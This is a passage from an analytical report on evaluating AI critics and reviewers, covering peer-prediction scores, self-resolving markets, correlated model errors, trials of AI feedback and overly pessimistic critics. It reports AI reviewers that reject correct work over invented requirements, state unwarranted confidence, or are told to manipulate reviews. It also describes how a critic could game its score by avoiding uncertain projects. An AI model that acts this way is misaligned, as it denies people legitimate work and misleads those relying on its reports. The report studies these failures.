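| Have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o reword it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The AI judge rated reviews by a model that had read only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had presumably read the paper. Both versions of GEM gave the model's reviews lower scores.

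The ranking of reviewers can depend on what the expert knows beforehand. Several large models beat the average human reviewer on GEM and GEM-S, but human reviewers came first when the expert also had a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models had been earning points for repeating the authors' own admissions, which human reviewers tend to leave out.

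In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested a score based on a model's judgment of whether two responses seem to be about the same source. They told some AI reviewers to work faithfully and others to manipulate their reviews or make little effort. Averaged over many papers, the score clearly separated the faithful reviewers from the others, but an AI judge that had not seen the papers preferred the unfaithful ones.

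For individual papers, the score ranked a pair of faithful reviews above a pair that included a bad one 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On translations and summaries, the figure was between 70% and 77%. Lu and colleagues' method was right only 42% of the time on the reviews. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the weak result to the task, because a review is about a twentieth as long as the paper and two honest reviewers may pick quite different points. The reviewers and the scoring model were all versions of GPT-4o mini, so newer models may do better. On this evidence, a funder could use such a score to compare critics across a hundred proposals, but not to decide whether to believe a particular review.

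### A market that settles itself

Most contracts in SCORE's replication market could never pay out based on a result. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays traders according to its own last forecast. Such a market could handle a question such as whether the robot project would succeed if the team worked in simulation, even if the team never does.

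Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster says q, and the final forecast turns out to be r, that forecaster earns

**r × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))**

A forecaster's score is positive when they moved the market towards its final value. Someone who lowers the forecast from 30% to 20% gains about 0.05 if the market ends at 15% and loses about 0.08 if it ends at 40%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because too few people came after them to provide a fair comparison. To score about 20 people and pay five a flat fee, the organiser would set the chance that the market closes after each forecast at 1 in 25.

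The formula pays a forecaster most, on average, when she reports what she expects the final forecast to be. The last forecaster will have seen her report and more. If she trusts the others to be honest, her best guess of the final forecast is her own current belief, so she does best by reporting it. If she expected better-informed people to settle on 15%, she would already believe 15% herself.

A forecaster might still exaggerate to pull later forecasters along, because they read her forecast and the payments are larger when the market ends up confident. Her influence shrinks as more people add information of their own. If each forecaster has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' bound shows that 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the distortion below one percentage point. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. With enough people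 between each forecaster and the last one, truth-telling is an equilibrium. Everyone could also repeat the previous forecast, but then nobody would earn anything.

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, risk-neutral and start from the same prior. Each must also have a clue of some minimum strength, and the clues must be independent given the true answer. For AI critics, independence is the hardest condition to meet. Forty-five copies of one model have barely more information than one copy, so the last forecaster would be hardly better informed than the first.

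Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to test their market. Lehmann describes a related experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people completed ten forecasting tasks. The researchers told some of them that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of a group of proven forecasters. These participants were significantly more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcomes. But the proven forecasters were scored on real outcomes, so the experiment shows that people will work to match a good reference, but not that a market can produce one without outcomes.

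In an earlier experiment, from 2014, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann cautions that the game made coordination unusually easy and that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

### When honest critics share a mistake

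Even a perfect mechanism of this kind only gets critics to report what they believe, whether or not it is true. Robertson and Koyejo say their own score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness".

Suppose several AI critics have learned an outdated rule about sample sizes, so they wrongly complain about the sample in 30% of proposals, nearly always the same ones. One critic's complaint then raises the chance of another's from 0.3 to 0.9, and each scores log 3, or about 1.10, which is more than the 0.69 for finding a real flaw. A specialist who knows the rule is outdated says the sample is large enough, which lowers the expert's estimate of the chance of a complaint to, say, 0.1. When the AI critic complains anyway, the specialist loses 1.10 and gets the lowest score, even though all of them were honest and only the specialist was right.

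The shared signal may have nothing to do with quality. If reviewers agreed to reject every proposal whose title has an even number of letters, their verdicts would predict each other perfectly. If half the titles were even, each verdict would score log 2, the same as a verdict based on the real flaw. AI critics could do something similar without agreeing to, since they may all react to the same turn of phrase.

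Pairs of AI reviewers make the same criticism far more often than pairs of humans do, and there is good evidence that models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, but if they had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

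Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong. A funder should still prefer them because they make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are the ones peer prediction is most likely to reward.

### How far the remedies go

An obvious remedy is to compare critics from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps so little. If two critics each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

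**p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity and found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If two critics each accept 20% of false claims, choosing them from different families instead of the same one would reduce the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each critic's error rate to 10% would reduce it to 4.2%, even if they came from the same family. In the actual data, mixing families lowered the share from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

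Another remedy is to give no credit for what a model would have said. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes this for people who are paid to label data and may be using a chatbot. The organiser generates labels with a language model and rewards only the agreement that those labels don't explain. In the sample-size example, the organiser's model would make the same mistaken complaint, the expert would already put the chance of hearing it again at 0.9, and the critics would earn nothing for repeating it. The method works only if the organiser's model shares the error. It also removes the reward for any correct point that model makes, so an AI critic could earn points only for noticing things the organiser's model misses.

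Human reviews add information that the models lack. Xu and colleagues say their method requires human reviews, because if every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's text, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. But people share mistakes too. The Swedish reviewers who marked women down in the 1990s would have been rewarded under peer prediction, because their scores would have helped to predict each other's.

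Prelec and others have suggested picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted, so that an informed minority can win. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's famous big city. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than people predicted, and the method picks it. This requires some respondents to know the truth, so the method fails if every critic learned the outdated rule.

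Contradictions can expose some errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two models that accept both share an error. As many as 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could prove at least 11% false. It misses any mistake the models make consistently. For example, critics that apply the outdated rule would say the sample is too small and deny that it is large enough.

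Organisers can also compare the critics with a trusted set of answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who wrote those answers share the critics' biases, the comparison will be wrong with no sign of the error. The paper gives a method for estimating the shared bias, but every real panel in its tests failed a preliminary check of the method's assumptions.

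When the truth is available but takes effort to obtain, checking a few randomly chosen reports against it may be better than any of these methods. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares plain spot checks with hybrid schemes that use peer prediction for the unchecked reports. In a hybrid scheme, reviewers can save effort by all basing their reports on something easy to see, such as the letters in a title. Under fairly general conditions, plain spot checks therefore keep reviewers honest with no more checking than the hybrids need.

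A funder could spot-check the comment about the robot team's dataset by paying someone to open the files in a random tenth of cases. It can't spot-check the advice to work in simulation. Peer prediction can still score that advice, but a high score would mean only that other critics were likely to say something similar.

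## Trials of what happens when people follow AI feedback

If many teams get the same kind of advice as the hospital-robot team, a randomised trial can show whether it tends to help. A good forecasting record can't show this, because a critic can correctly predict that a project will fail without offering any useful advice. Good advice can also make a critic's forecast wrong by preventing the predicted failure.

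In a hypothetical trial, a funder backs 200 teams, each with a 20% chance of success without advice. A critic forecasts 20% for every team and writes each one a page of advice, but the funder passes the advice on to only 100 teams, chosen at random. The table shows three ways this could turn out.

| Advice | Successes among 100 teams without it | Successes among 100 teams with it | Critic's Brier score on the advised teams |
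|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 20 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Helpful | 20 | 35 | 0.25 |
| Harmful | 20 | 5 | 0.07 |

The critic's Brier score is worst when its advice helps and best when its advice ruins projects, so the advice can be judged only by comparing the teams that saw it with the teams that didn't. The teams that didn't see it also provide a fair test of the critic's forecasts, because the critic could not influence them. A funder could test both the advice and the forecasts in one trial by recording a forecast for every team and showing the critique to half of them.

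Researchers have to assign AI feedback to teams at random, because teams that ask for it or choose to follow it may be better organised and would have done better anyway.

### Feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

One of the largest trials of AI feedback, run at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested feedback on reviews, not on papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) describes a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms. Reviewers received its comments about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore them. Authors and other reviewers never saw the comments.

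The team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of these, and its comments on another 829 failed automatic quality checks, so 18,946 received it.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the first figure leaves out reviews that were good to begin with. But even if reviewers had revised none of those, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22%, still more than twice the control rate.

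| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in a review's length (words) | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' replies (words) | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to those replies (words) | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion (%) | 30.6 | 31.7 |
| Papers accepted (%) | 30.8 | 32.3 |

The feedback clearly made reviews and discussions longer. Its effect on acceptance rates was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from no change to an increase of about three percentage points.

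It is harder to say whether the reviews got better. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the earlier versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews whose writers adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% applies only to reviews of that kind. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After learning from the feedback that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The new question is more precise, but the trial did not measure whether answering such questions improved the papers or only took up the authors' time.

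Clearer reviews may not fully explain the longer replies, because authors wrote an average of 840 words even in reply to reviews that reviewers left unchanged after receiving feedback. Perhaps one reviewer's sharper questions led authors to write more to all their reviewers.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had an AI system review the papers themselves. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, and cost under a dollar per paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and everyone could see which review came from the AI.

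The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, which was probably wise. The system used GPT-5, and Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that GPT-5 accepted nearly two-thirds of 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted less than 25% of submissions.

Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated their agreement with statements about that review from −2 to 2. The table shows the gap between the average ratings of AI and human reviews on eight of the nine criteria, with positive numbers favouring the AI.

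| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
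| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were that they picked at minor issues and were too long. Biswas and colleagues' test with planted errors fits the first complaint. The system caught 64% of 783 errors overall, but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. One stage of the system looked for that kind of error and caught 53%, so the final review left out some of the errors that stage had found.

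Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI reviews had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that they had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI reviews had changed their view of the paper.

### Why a survey is weaker than a trial

The people who answered the AAAI survey may not be typical. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. They also returned 2,500 about human reviews, so quite different groups of authors may have rated the two kinds. Opinions also vary between settings. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

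Even a larger or more representative survey would have had no comparison group, because every paper got an AI review. Nobody knows which papers the committee would have accepted without one, or how the authors would have revised them. If the 13.8% who changed their minds were mostly persuaded by mistaken objections, the AI reviews made the decisions worse. If the organisers had given AI reviews to a random half of the papers, they could have compared the decisions and final versions between the two halves.

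Authors also received the survey with their reviews, before they had tried to act on the advice. Testimonials have the same problem. ICML, a third machine-learning conference, offered authors AI feedback before they submitted papers in 2026, and one author wrote that it went deeper than a competing service they had paid for. That may be true, but finding out whether the feedback made a difference requires a comparison with similar papers.

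### Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023

Business owners can report how much money they made, an outcome that research lacks. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that used this measure with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. Half could ask for advice on WhatsApp from an assistant running on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

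The other half received a business guide. Any help might prompt owners to think harder about their business or give the researchers more positive answers, so a control group that received nothing would have made the AI look more effective than it was. Hardly any owners seem to have used the guide, since only one of the 640 mentioned it when describing changes to their business.

Over the next two months, the AI assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But Otis and colleagues also split the owners by how well their businesses had been doing beforehand. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, because the margin of error in the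 working paper just included zero for the stronger half but excluded it for the weaker half.

The two halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner, but followed different suggestions. Among the weaker businesses, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was about 12 points higher with the assistant. Cutting prices loses money unless it brings in enough extra customers. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives examples of what the stronger owners did instead: a cybercafé began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

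This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but the owners chose which suggestions to follow, and the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing the results. The stronger owners might, for instance, have had more cash to try things out.

If the explanation is right, the value of a critique depends partly on how well the reader can pick out the comments that matter. An experienced author can ignore nine quibbles in an AI review and fix the one serious flaw, while a less experienced author may fix only the quibbles because they are easier.

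### How an average hides gains and losses

An average effect of zero can mean that advice did nothing, or that it helped some people and hurt others. For example, 20 of 100 research teams might succeed without advice. If advice causes 10 of those teams to fail and 10 of the others to succeed, the total is still 20, and no one can identify afterwards which teams it affected.

Researchers can compare groups of teams, such as experienced and inexperienced ones, but should choose the groups in advance. Someone who tries 20 unrelated ways of splitting the results will find about one "significant" difference by luck. Otis and colleagues registered three splits before the trial (past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT), and only past performance made a difference.

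A large average gain can also mislead, because a few firms can account for all of it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a trial with 515 fast-growing startups in which the treated firms earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control firms, with the largest gains among the top tenth of firms. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every control firm and 90 of every 100 treated firms earned $1,000, while the other 10 treated firms earned $10,000 each. The treated firms would average $1,900, or 1.9 times as much as the control firms, although nine in ten had gained nothing.

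This trial is more recent than the Kenyan one, but it did not test AI criticism of anyone's plans. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the firms got access to AI models and technical training during a ten-week programme. The treated firms also got case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control firms attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The result shows that information about using AI can raise revenue quickly, but AI criticism of a founder's business plan might have a quite different effect.

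Another recent trial was closer to business planning, but it scored only the plans. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage averaged 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for 16 students who did not. If the tool had no effect, a gap that large would still appear about one time in 20. Plan scores are also only a proxy for business results, and the research ideas whose ratings fell once someone had carried them out show the risk of relying on scores for plans.

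### Trials that nobody has finished

More evidence on revenue and profit should arrive soon. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026) registers a trial with 600 firms in four equal groups, which get an AI assistant, business-management software, both or neither. The trial will measure sales and profits, with a final survey in 2027. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of a language model as a mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. A third trial, in Tanzania, is due to end in December 2026 (*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, 2026).

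These trials last longer than the Kenyan one, but they will provide little evidence about whether AI advice helps a firm survive for five years. The evidence for research projects is even thinner. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026), a review of experiments in live peer review, Boudreau notes that researchers have done only limited causal work on how scientists evaluate one another's work.

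Long trials are rare partly because they need so many projects. If advice raised a project's chance of success from 20% to 30%, which would be a large effect, a trial would need about 300 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At £50,000 each, those 600 projects would cost £30 million, and CRANE's whole budget would pay for only 11. Several funders could share the work by giving AI feedback to a random half of the projects they were going to fund anyway and agreeing in advance to check the results after five years. The extra cost would then be mostly for the follow-up.

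A trial in ordinary journal review would be much quicker, but Li could not find one that tested AI reviews under realistic conditions. Journal authors usually have to answer every point a reviewer makes, which AAAI-26 did not require for its AI review, so minor criticisms take up more of authors' time at a journal. Li has seen an AI make more than 30 points about one paper. If each took half an hour to answer, the authors would spend more than 15 hours on them, even if only two mattered.

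A journal could test whether AI feedback is worth following by adding an AI review to a random half of its submissions and requiring authors to answer it as they would any other review. Specialists who did not know which papers had received an AI review could then compare the final versions, and authors could record how long their replies took. The journal should also count withdrawn papers, since some authors might give up on a sound paper when faced with a list of 30 objections.

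## The risk of rewarding confident pessimism

Confident pessimism means predicting failure or listing flaws with more certainty than the evidence warrants. A funder can unintentionally reward it, since a list of 30 objections can look thorough even if only two matter. Predictions of failure can also be mistaken for good judgement because most ambitious projects fail.

### A critic that always predicts failure

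In the earlier example, 10 of 100 proposals succeeded. Critic A gave each proposal a 10% chance of success, while critic B gave 20 of them a 40% chance and the rest 2.5%. A third critic, C, gives all 100 a 0% chance.

C is right about 90 of the 100 proposals. B is too, if the funder treats any forecast below 50% as a prediction of failure, because B never gave a proposal more than a 40% chance of success. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish B, whose highest-rated proposals included eight of the ten successes, from C, which could have given the same answers without reading any of them.

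The Brier score puts the critics in the right order. C pays 1 for each success and nothing for each failure, which averages to 0.10, compared with 0.09 for A and 0.0675 for B. But C is only 0.01 behind A, and a gap that small takes a long time to show. When a project fails, C's penalty is 0.01 lower than A's, and when one succeeds, it is 0.19 higher. With one success in ten, the difference has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.06. After n independent cases the standard error is 0.06/√n, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors when

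**0.01 = 2 × 0.06 ÷ √n**

which gives n = 144. A funder that settles 20 cases a year would need more than seven years.

Until then, C may well lead A. It does so whenever fewer than one in 20 of the settled cases has succeeded. After 10 cases, this means no successes, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. After 50 cases, it means at most two successes, which still has a probability of 11%.

The logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, penalizes C more heavily. A critic's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the critic gave to what happened. C gave every success a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite, so a single success puts C behind any critic who gave that success a nonzero probability. C could avoid the infinite penalty by saying 1% or 0.1% instead. The table shows the average penalties (using natural logarithms) for critics that give every proposal the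 same forecast.

| Forecast for every proposal | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (critic A) | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001% | 0.100 | 1.38 |
| 0% (critic C) | 0.100 | Infinite |

Lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% adds about 0.14 to the logarithmic penalty. Below 1%, each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.22 or 0.23, so the penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score never gets worse than 0.10 however low the forecast goes. The logarithmic score also needs fewer cases to separate a critic who always says 1% from A by two standard errors, about 99 compared with 178 for the Brier score.

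The drawback is that one careless forecast of 0% for a project that succeeds would ruin an otherwise excellent record, so an organiser would probably have to limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%. Neither score penalises undue pessimism until a project succeeds. If the first 10 projects all fail, the critic with the lowest forecasts has the best record under both.

### What a missed success costs

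Both scores measure forecast accuracy without accounting for what the projects are worth. Suppose the funder gains 20 units from each success and loses 1 on each failure. Funding all 100 proposals yields 10 × 20 − 90, or 110. Funding only the 20 that B prefers yields 8 × 20 − 12, or 148. A funder that follows C funds nothing and gets 0.

More generally, a project is worth funding when its chance of success is above

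**loss ÷ (gain + loss)**

which here is 1/21, or 4.8%. A's forecast of 10% is above this line and C's forecast of 0% is below it, so a gap of 0.01 in the Brier score costs the funder 110 units.

Pessimism does less harm when a success is worth less. If a success gained only 5 units, funding everything would lose 40, funding B's favourites would gain 28, and C's advice to fund nothing would be better than funding everything. A would give the same advice as C, because the break-even chance of success would rise to 16.7%. So a funder can't say how much harm a pessimistic critic does without deciding what a success is worth. For research, nobody knows this number well, and a few projects may account for most of the total, as two of the 30 Kickstarter campaigns did.

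### Rejected projects never prove the critic wrong

The calculation assumed that someone eventually learns how all 100 proposals turned out. A funder that follows C funds none of them, so it gets no outcomes to check C's judgments against.

Real critics recommend some projects, but they can still improve their scores by avoiding uncertain ones. Suppose a critic estimates that a proposal has a 30% chance of success. If it reports that estimate and the funder goes ahead, its expected Brier score on the project is 0.21. If it reports 2% instead, the funder rejects the proposal and the critic gets no score. A critic ranked by its average score on funded projects does best by recommending only near-certain successes, which are often the least ambitious projects.

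People who choose whom to trust are in a similar position. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of strangers and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in a game with money at stake. The participants greatly underestimated how many strangers were trustworthy, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Those who then learned how every stranger would have behaved, including the ones they hadn't trusted, became less cynical. Those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted remained more cynical, as did those who got no feedback. A funder's files are normally one-sided in the same way, with outcomes only for the proposals it funded.

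Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that anyone who repeats what worked and avoids what didn't will become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, even without a gloomy temperament. They call this the hot stove effect.

Suppose a funder tries two projects in each of 100 unfamiliar fields, and half of all projects in every field would succeed. In about 25 fields both projects fail, and the funder never returns to them. In another 25 both succeed, so those fields look better than they are, but the funder keeps investing there and soon learns the true rate. It ends up with the right estimate for 75 fields and an estimate of zero for the other 25, so it believes that about 37% of projects succeed when the true figure is 50%. Its overall estimate is too low because it stopped investing in the fields it had underestimated and so never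 corrected those estimates.

Denrell and March find that this bias is strongest against risky and novel options, the ones a research funder would least like to lose. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an option less often once it looks inferior, rather than giving up on it entirely. An AI critic would be this kind of learner if a funder retrained it every year on the results of its own recommendations.

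### Why harsh critics seem clever

Without outcomes, a funder may judge a critic by how expert it sounds, and this too can favour the pessimist. The Dish (2014) recounts an experiment that the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel". She edited excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same critic, making a positive and a negative version of each, and asked 55 students what they thought of the reviewer. The students found the negative reviewer more intelligent and competent, but less warm.

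A second set of materials used real, unedited reviews. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people?*, negative reviewers seemed more expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review's content as better and more forceful. This matters for panels that grade critiques without reading the documents, like the three former editors in King and Worthington's study.

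The effect depends on what readers expect. Most product reviews are positive, and in the twelve studies Kim and Goodman (2023) report in *Are Critics More Credible?*, people generally considered negative reviewers less credible. In one study, negative reviewers of batteries and chocolates averaged 3.94 for credibility, compared with 4.61 for positive ones. For public parking and the vehicle-licensing office, where people expect complaints, the ratings were almost equal (4.21 and 4.24). Kim and Goodman conclude that a negative review damages its writer when it breaks a norm of positivity. Grant and journal reviewers work under no such norm, since most applications fail and authors expect criticism, so a harsh critic probably loses little credibility there. It is less certain that the critic gains any, as in Amabile's experiment.

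Amabile had also found, in work with Ann Glazebrook, that people became more critical when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience. Berg (2020), in *Brilliant and Benevolent*, calls the combination a "cruelty incentive" because tearing down an idea is a way to look smart and takes much less effort than having a good one. Developers may train a language model on people's ratings of its critiques. If the raters mistake harshness for expertise, the training could make the model harsher, even though it has no standing to protect.

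Berg argues that a more generous attitude can produce better forecasts. His main evidence is a study in which 339 circus professionals watched videos of new acts and predicted how well each would do with the public. He then compared the predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members, according to Louise Lee's 2016 article for Stanford's business school. Performers who create acts predicted the success of other people's acts better than the managers who choose which acts reach the stage. The managers did no better than laypeople and tended to undervalue the most novel acts.

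The creators also liked all the acts more than the managers did. Berg found that people with a higher opinion of the acts in general made more accurate forecasts, especially about the novel ones. This is a correlation, and liking an act is different from predicting that it will succeed. A warm attitude towards an idea does not always help, since creators overrated their own acts.

A follow-up experiment is better evidence about cause. Berg randomly assigned people either to invent product ideas or to write down criteria for judging them, then asked everyone to rank four other products. The inventors were more likely to put the best product first. But Berg chose a set where the best product was also highly novel, so the test favoured anyone open to novelty. If the novel product had been a poor one, the inventors might have done worse.

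### AI reviewers that reject correct work

The clearest evidence that AI critics find too much fault comes from computer code and mathematics, where testers can find out within minutes whether the work is correct. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses 114 pairs of chip designs written in code. Both designs in a pair were meant to meet the same specification, but simulations showed that only one did. Twelve models judged each design separately, without running it. Altogether, they accepted faulty designs 59 times and rejected correct ones 325 times.

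The table shows four of the models. The last column gives the calculated share of rejections that would be right if only one design in ten were faulty.

| Model | Faulty designs accepted (%) | Correct designs rejected (%) | Rejections that would be right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 86 |

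GPT-4.1 did slightly better than Claude Haiku 5.5 on the faulty designs, but engineers using it would soon learn to ignore it, because five of every six rejections would be mistaken. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faults, so the models differed mainly in their rate of false rejections, which ranged from 2% to 59%.

Many of the false rejections rested on requirements the models had invented, such as ones about timing or coding conventions. Others misapplied the rules of the language or objected to code that the language allows. Models that gave short answers were also badly overconfident. They reported near-certainty but were wrong a sixth to a third of the time. One of them, Gemma 4, claimed full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts.

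One easily fixed cause was that Mahmud's standard instructions asked for the verdict before the reason. In 15 cases, a model gave its verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. When Mahmud put the reason first and told the models to trace the logic step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. The tracing instruction did not help when the verdict still came first. Asking one model five times and taking the majority answer did not help either, because the five answers were identical for more than 90% of designs.

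Asking a model for more criticism can make it reject more correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models judge whether short programs were correct. On average, the models wrongly rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a corrected version.

These figures are out of date. Farrag (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, using the same programs and scoring, and got false rejection rates of 14.9% and 20.3%. The richer request still raised false rejections by a similar proportion, but from a much lower level.

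Some of the remaining "false" rejections were correct. Farrag checked the programs more thoroughly and found defects in 79 that had passed an earlier audit of the answer key. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in the programs the models had rejected. Still, a faulty answer key can make an accurate critic look pessimistic, as with the untouched papers in the planted-error tests.

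Asking for explanations and fixes led to more false alarms, but it also produced useful repairs. Farrag estimates that in a batch of 100 programs with 10 faulty ones, it would add two false rejections and supply about nine working repairs. Developers may well accept that, but they should test the repairs, because when a model rejected a correct program and proposed a change, the changed version failed its tests or did not run in 29% of cases.

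The trade-off between finding flaws and inventing them was already a concern in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Farrag cites the CriticGPT paper, by McAleese and colleagues, for the point that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or dwell on trivial ones. The recent results show that better models can miss fewer flaws while also inventing fewer, so a funder no longer has to accept a harsh critic to get a perceptive one.

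### When the reviewer's advice goes back to the author

A false alarm does no damage if the author ignores it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, used a language model as the author and measured what it did with criticism. The model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer, and the author model had one chance to revise each rejected answer.

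| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Final answers correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 52 |

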